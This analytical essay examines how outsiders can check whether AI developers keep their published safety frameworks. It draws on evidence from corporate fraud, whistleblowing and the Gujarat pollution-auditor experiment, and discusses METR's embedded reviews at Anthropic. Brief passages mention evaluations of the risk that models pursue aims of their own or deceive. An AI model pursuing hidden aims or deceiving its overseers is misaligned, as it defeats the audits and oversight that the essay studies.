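Employees see how managers behave when a rule is inconvenient, and a study of company culture suggests that their opinions contain information that official statements lack. *The Value of Corporate Culture*, a 2014 summary of the research, reports that 85 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 described their values on their websites. About 70 percent advertised integrity and respect. How prominently a company advertised its values had no significant correlation with its performance.

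*The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) used surveys of employees at more than 1,000 American companies, which asked, among other things, whether managers' actions matched their words. It reported that companies performed better when employees considered top managers trustworthy and ethical. Publicly traded companies found it harder to sustain such integrity, which is a reason to watch Anthropic after its stock market listing.

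The economist Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, pointed out that the data compare companies at one time, so success might improve employees' opinion of their managers rather than the other way around. The study's researchers tried to allow for this. The study supports asking employees, but because it measured business performance rather than whether companies kept their rules, it does not show that employees' answers would identify a binding safety framework.

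A survey at an AI developer should therefore ask about events, for example: "In the past year, did you see anyone shorten a required safety test to meet a launch date?" Safety teams are small, so employees may fear that managers will recognise their answers. *Randomised response* can protect them. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then proves nothing about any one person, but if *p* is the true share who saw such an event, the expected share of "yes" answers is

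½ + ½*p*

If 120 of 200 employees (60 percent) answer "yes", *p* is about 20 percent. The protection makes the estimate less precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 to 34 percent. The result also doesn't show how many events occurred, since the estimated 40 witnesses may all have seen the same shortened test.

### Estimating the breaches nobody found

Even investigators with access to records find only some misconduct. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. After Andersen's criminal indictment in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to expose old frauds before anyone could blame them for those frauds, and journalists and investors were watching these companies closely.

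The researchers treated a company as an Andersen client if Andersen had signed one of its financial reports in 2001. They counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and were discovered later, so the extra scrutiny could not have changed whether companies committed them. If Andersen's clients and other companies committed fraud equally often, any difference in the number discovered must come from the difference in scrutiny.

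Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the normal chance that a fraud comes to light, and *d*ₐ the chance for a former Andersen client. Then

(share of other companies caught) / (share of Andersen clients caught) = *fd* / *fd*ₐ = *d* / *d*ₐ

Suppose investigators expose fraud at 27 of 300 former Andersen clients and 9 of 300 other companies. The ratio of the second rate to the first is one third. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, *d*ₐ is 1 and the normal chance of detection is one third, but if it missed some, the normal chance is lower.

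Dyck and colleagues estimated that about one fraud in three comes to light in normal times. They concluded that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud each year, with a confidence interval from 7 to 14 percent.

The estimate of hidden fraud would be too high if Andersen's clients, which included Enron and WorldCom, were more dishonest than other auditors' clients from the start. But Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey found in 2004 that Andersen's large clients had not corrected their published accounts significantly more often than other auditors' clients.

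The same correction can show that a short list of known breaches is weak evidence of the total. If outsiders find four breaches of an AI developer's framework and the chance of finding each is one third, the best estimate of the total is 4 ÷ ⅓ = 12, of which eight remain hidden. With so few cases, the 95 percent range for the total is wide, from 5 to 27. A clean record is also weak evidence of compliance, because a developer that had committed three breaches would have a 30 percent chance (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) that outsiders had found none of them.

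A detection rate of one third is only an illustration for AI, because nobody has measured the actual rate. Outsiders will notice almost every failure to publish a required document and almost no failure to encrypt a model's weights, so an analyst should correct the count separately for each kind of promise. OpenAI disclosed about a third of its known incidents, but that figure can't be used as the detection rate because it measures what the company chose to publish, not what others can discover.

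Researchers could repeat the Andersen method only if scrutiny increased at some developers for reasons unrelated to their conduct. The California investigation does not qualify, because it began with an incident at OpenAI. Inspections of developers chosen at random would be much better.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often expose what official monitors miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended less on investors, auditors and the SEC than on employees, the media and industry regulators. Access to information and the prospect of a financial reward made people more likely to come forward. In the version published in 2010, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers,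 and 14 percent in other industries. A gap this large suggests that rewards matter, although health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies from retaliation but offers them no reward. The protection covers only employees in safety roles, so an engineer who only prepares models for release may fall outside it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes one, and pass reports to their directors at least once a quarter. These reports could become a valuable part of the audit trail.

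California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. A company now violates the law if it breaks the framework it has published under SB 53, but it may not if it breaks a promise that appears only in a separate voluntary document. If a developer makes its most ambitious commitments only in such documents, employees who report that it ignored them could have the least protection.

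Federal securities law can fill part of the gap. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. An employee who reported that a developer had misled its investors about its safeguards could receive a large award, but reporting a broken safety promise that did not mislead investors would earn nothing.

### Accounts from people who left

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they are not a representative sample of staff. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety staff think that managers ignore its rules and 80 think that managers follow them. If half of the critics and a tenth of the others leave, the former staff will include ten critics and eight others. Critics will then make up 56 percent of the former staff, compared with 20 percent of the original team. The critics may still be right, but counting them does not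 show how common their view was.

Other pressures discourage insiders from criticising the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the threat after press reports and said it had never carried it out. Current employees may also stay quiet because they hold shares or hope for promotion. When one of them admits something awkward, as Karnofsky did about the pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, the admission deserves extra weight because it goes against the speaker's interests.

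An analyst can reduce these biases by using former employees' accounts to find claims to check, rather than accepting their overall judgments of the company. "Managers didn't care about safety" is hard to check, but emails could confirm a specific claim such as "On 3 May the head of testing asked for two more weeks and the launch team refused." When former OpenAI employee Steven Adler said that the company had left a change off its list of revisions, anyone could verify it by comparing the two versions of the policy, regardless of why he left.

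An accurate warning helps only if someone acts on it. In May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president at Lehman, wrote to managers about possible accounting improprieties. On 12 June he told the bank's auditor, Ernst & Young, that Lehman was temporarily moving $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. The auditors met the board's audit committee the next day but, according to Valukas, did not mention the transfers, although the committee had asked to hear about every allegation Lee made.

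## Outside auditors and the conditions under which they report breaches

An outside auditor can read records that a company would not publish. This access helps the public only if the auditor reports what the records show, and the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Ernst & Young's silence about Lehman's transfers shows that such an auditor may withhold what it knows. A controlled experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how often auditors conceal breaches and how much of this concealment better incentives can prevent.

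### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, whereas a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

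Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they assigned 233 at random to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
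2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per plant and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The share of readings over the legal limit was:

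| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false passing reports by about 80 percent. If auditors rarely reported a breach where there was none, they reported about 35 percent of the readings above the limit under the old system and about 86 percent under the new one.

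The old reports also bunched just under the limit. For particles in the air, 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. If the bunching had come from plants doing just enough to comply, the engineers would have found it too.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing result at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the new system.

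The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise when it began. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

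### Why the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old one. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated difference fell to 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval that barely excludes zero. The effect on emissions is therefore less certain than the effect on the auditors' honesty.

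The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often stayed over the limit. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports gave plants a reason to pollute less because the regulator was willing to act on them.

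American evidence also suggests that regulators matter. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities under the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised to look for and report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if the promise had been made without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace enforcement. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, a summary of the research, Short suggests that activists can provide some of the necessary surveillance.

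In a related working paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that promised to police themselves later had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators then watched them less. Both effects appeared only at facilities with clean records. The facilities chose whether to make the promise, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment. But it suggests that auditors should spend the most time on companies that have broken rules before, and that a promise to self-police is a poor reason to inspect those companies less.

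California's SB 53 provides little of this surveillance for AI developers, but outside reviewers could supply some of it.

### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

In a *compliance review*, an independent outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. When they wrote, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews.

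The proposal covers six choices: who conducts the review, what evidence they use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how a finding of noncompliance affects the company's plans, and when the review takes place. For each choice, it offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. The invented promise to give outside testers six weeks with every new model shows how much these choices matter. The entries in this table are illustrations, not the paper's own recommendations:

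| Choice | A minimal review | A comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | An accounting firm | Accountants and AI specialists working together |
| Evidence | Documents that the company selects | Test logs, release schedules and interviews that the reviewer selects |
| Method | Confirm that the company has a six-week procedure | Compare the dates for every model, including upgrades that the company did not call new |
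| Publication | A one-line opinion | A finding on each clause, with a note of what the company redacted |
| Response to a breach | A private letter to managers | A delayed release or a public explanation |
| Timing | Once a year | Once a year and before each major release |

A company that avoided keeping its promise by calling its new model an upgrade would pass the minimal review and probably fail the comprehensive one. The minimal review resembles certification under Responsible Care, in which auditors checked management systems. The comprehensive review costs more and gives more outsiders access to secrets that thieves or competitors might want.

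### How much confidence an audit deserves

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels*. They range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

An assurance level describes the strength of the audit, not the safety of the company, so a rigorous audit could give the public great confidence that a company is breaking its rules. A weak audit that finds no breach justifies little confidence about whether the company is complying.

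An auditor's level of access matters because auditors often depend on what the company tells them. If a developer says it completed all its required tests before a release, an auditor could accept the statement, ask to see the test report, or obtain the original computer logs and repeat some of the tests. An auditor who accepted the statement would miss a lie, and one who read only the report might miss a forgery. One who had the logs and repeated tests would be much harder to fool. Continuous access also makes it harder for a company to behave well only while the auditor is present. In Gujarat, plants knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder on those days.

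### The auditors that AI developers have chosen

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to resident examiners in banks and states that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions of certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

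In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

A third arrangement comes from the voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

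These arrangements differ from each other and from the Gujarat system in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the accord | Gujarat's new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company | The researchers, by lottery |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee | Unclear | Presumably each company | A central fund |
| Access | Close to an employee's, with limits | An agreed scope | No announced terms | Three visits a year |
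| Control over publication | Redactions but no veto | Redactions and requests for delay | No announced terms | Reports go to the regulator |
| Random rechecks by someone else | None announced | None announced | None announced | A fifth of readings |

METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR only free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do this work, and an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably replace it, which a bank cannot do with its government examiner.

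Copying the lottery would be difficult because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while METR, one of those few organisations, already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Other parts of the system would be easier to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund managed by a regulator, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's checks. Even if both teams came from the same small group of organisations, each would know that others might find what it had left out.

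### What the first reports tested

METR's published work on Anthropic shows how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines the company's assessment of the danger that its models would pursue aims of their own. The reviewers worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic did neither, and its comments changed none of their conclusions. But the reviewers relied solely on the company's internal risk report, so a false statement in it could have misled them.

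METR's next project was much more thorough. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen staff members and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and model performance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

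METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

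Access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of two. In the private one, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement may have been correct. But it left out how close Anthropic was to its threshold, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

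This comparison with a threshold is the closest these reports come to a compliance review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but, despite its close ties to the company, publicly disagreed about whether the models might have crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it may have decided this before reading METR's review.

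The reports mainly assess risks and the pace of research. They do not check whether Anthropic followed each clause of its framework, such as whether it tested models on time, consulted the right people or applied every required safeguard. OpenAI's earlier outside testing had a similar focus. Outside teams used their own methods to study abilities such as deception and hacking, and OpenAI described this work as a supplement to the evaluations under its Preparedness Framework.

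The accord's auditors may not fill this gap either. Their task is "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance with the accord, not with their safety frameworks, by 31 January 2027.

### How many decisions an auditor needs to check

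An auditor who does review compliance will usually have time to check only some of a company's decisions. If a share *p* of all decisions break the rule, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no breach is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a company breaches its policy in 5 percent of decisions, the chance that a random sample of 59 contains no breach is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. An auditor who finds no breach in 59 decisions can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the breach rate is below 5 percent. With only ten decisions, the auditor can say only that the rate is below about 26 percent, because a company that broke its rule in a quarter of cases would still have about a 6 percent chance of showing no breach in ten.

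This assumes that the auditor recognises and reports every breach in the sample. If the auditor reports only a share *s* of them, the formula becomes (1 − *sp*)ⁿ. The last column of this table uses the 35 percent from Gujarat's old system:

| Sampled decisions with no reported breach | Upper limit on the breach rate if the auditor reports every breach | Upper limit if the auditor reports 35% of breaches |
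|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 10% | 27% |
| 59 | 5% | 14% |
| 299 | 1% | 3% |

Ten decisions with no reported breach would be almost no evidence that a company follows its policy if the auditor were as lenient as those in Gujarat. Thirty such decisions from an honest auditor would be stronger evidence than 59 from a lenient one. The 35 percent figure is only illustrative for AI, where nobody has measured how many breaches auditors miss. Random rechecks would allow an estimate.

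Decisions about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold are rare and much more important than routine ones. Suppose a developer makes ten of them in a year, along with 1,000 routine decisions, such as who may have access to a model's weights. A random sample of 59 from all 1,010 decisions has a 55 percent chance of including none of the ten. The auditor should therefore check all ten and sample only the routine decisions.

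If all ten are clean and the auditor is reliable, the company broke no rule in any of them. The 26 percent figure applies only to predictions about future decisions, and it assumes that keeping the rule will cost the company no more than before.

The sample must also come from a complete list. Lehman left the riskiest part of its Archstone deal out of its risk figures, so auditors sampling the listed risks would not have found it. An auditor of an AI company could compare the company's list of evaluations with its computing logs to look for models that staff trained or used without the required tests.

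### Auditing an empty rule

A serious objection to compliance reviews is that a company can pass easily by promising very little. A clean report could make an empty framework look respectable. Like the fines under SB 53, regular audits could also encourage companies to replace precise promises with vague ones.

Auditors can reduce this problem by reporting how much of the framework they could test. Suppose two developers each have 40 clauses in their frameworks. Only four of the first developer's clauses are testable, and it keeps them all. All 40 of the second developer's clauses are testable, and it keeps 36. If a report gave only compliance rates, the first developer would look better, with 100 percent against 90. If the report also showed that 36 of the first developer's clauses were untestable, readers could see that it had passed a much easier audit.

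A framework with precise clauses may still not constrain the company, so the auditor should also look for decisions that the company changed because of it. Whether a binding framework protects the public is a separate question, which an adequacy review would address.

A company can still weaken its rules after a bad audit. The Gujarat plants couldn't, because the law set their pollution limits. They could only cut their emissions, pay the penalties or mislead the new auditors. An AI developer can also rewrite its framework, so an auditor should report any later loosening of the clauses that the developer broke.

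The accord will soon provide an example of this problem. The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place, so some may write the standards already knowing who will check them.
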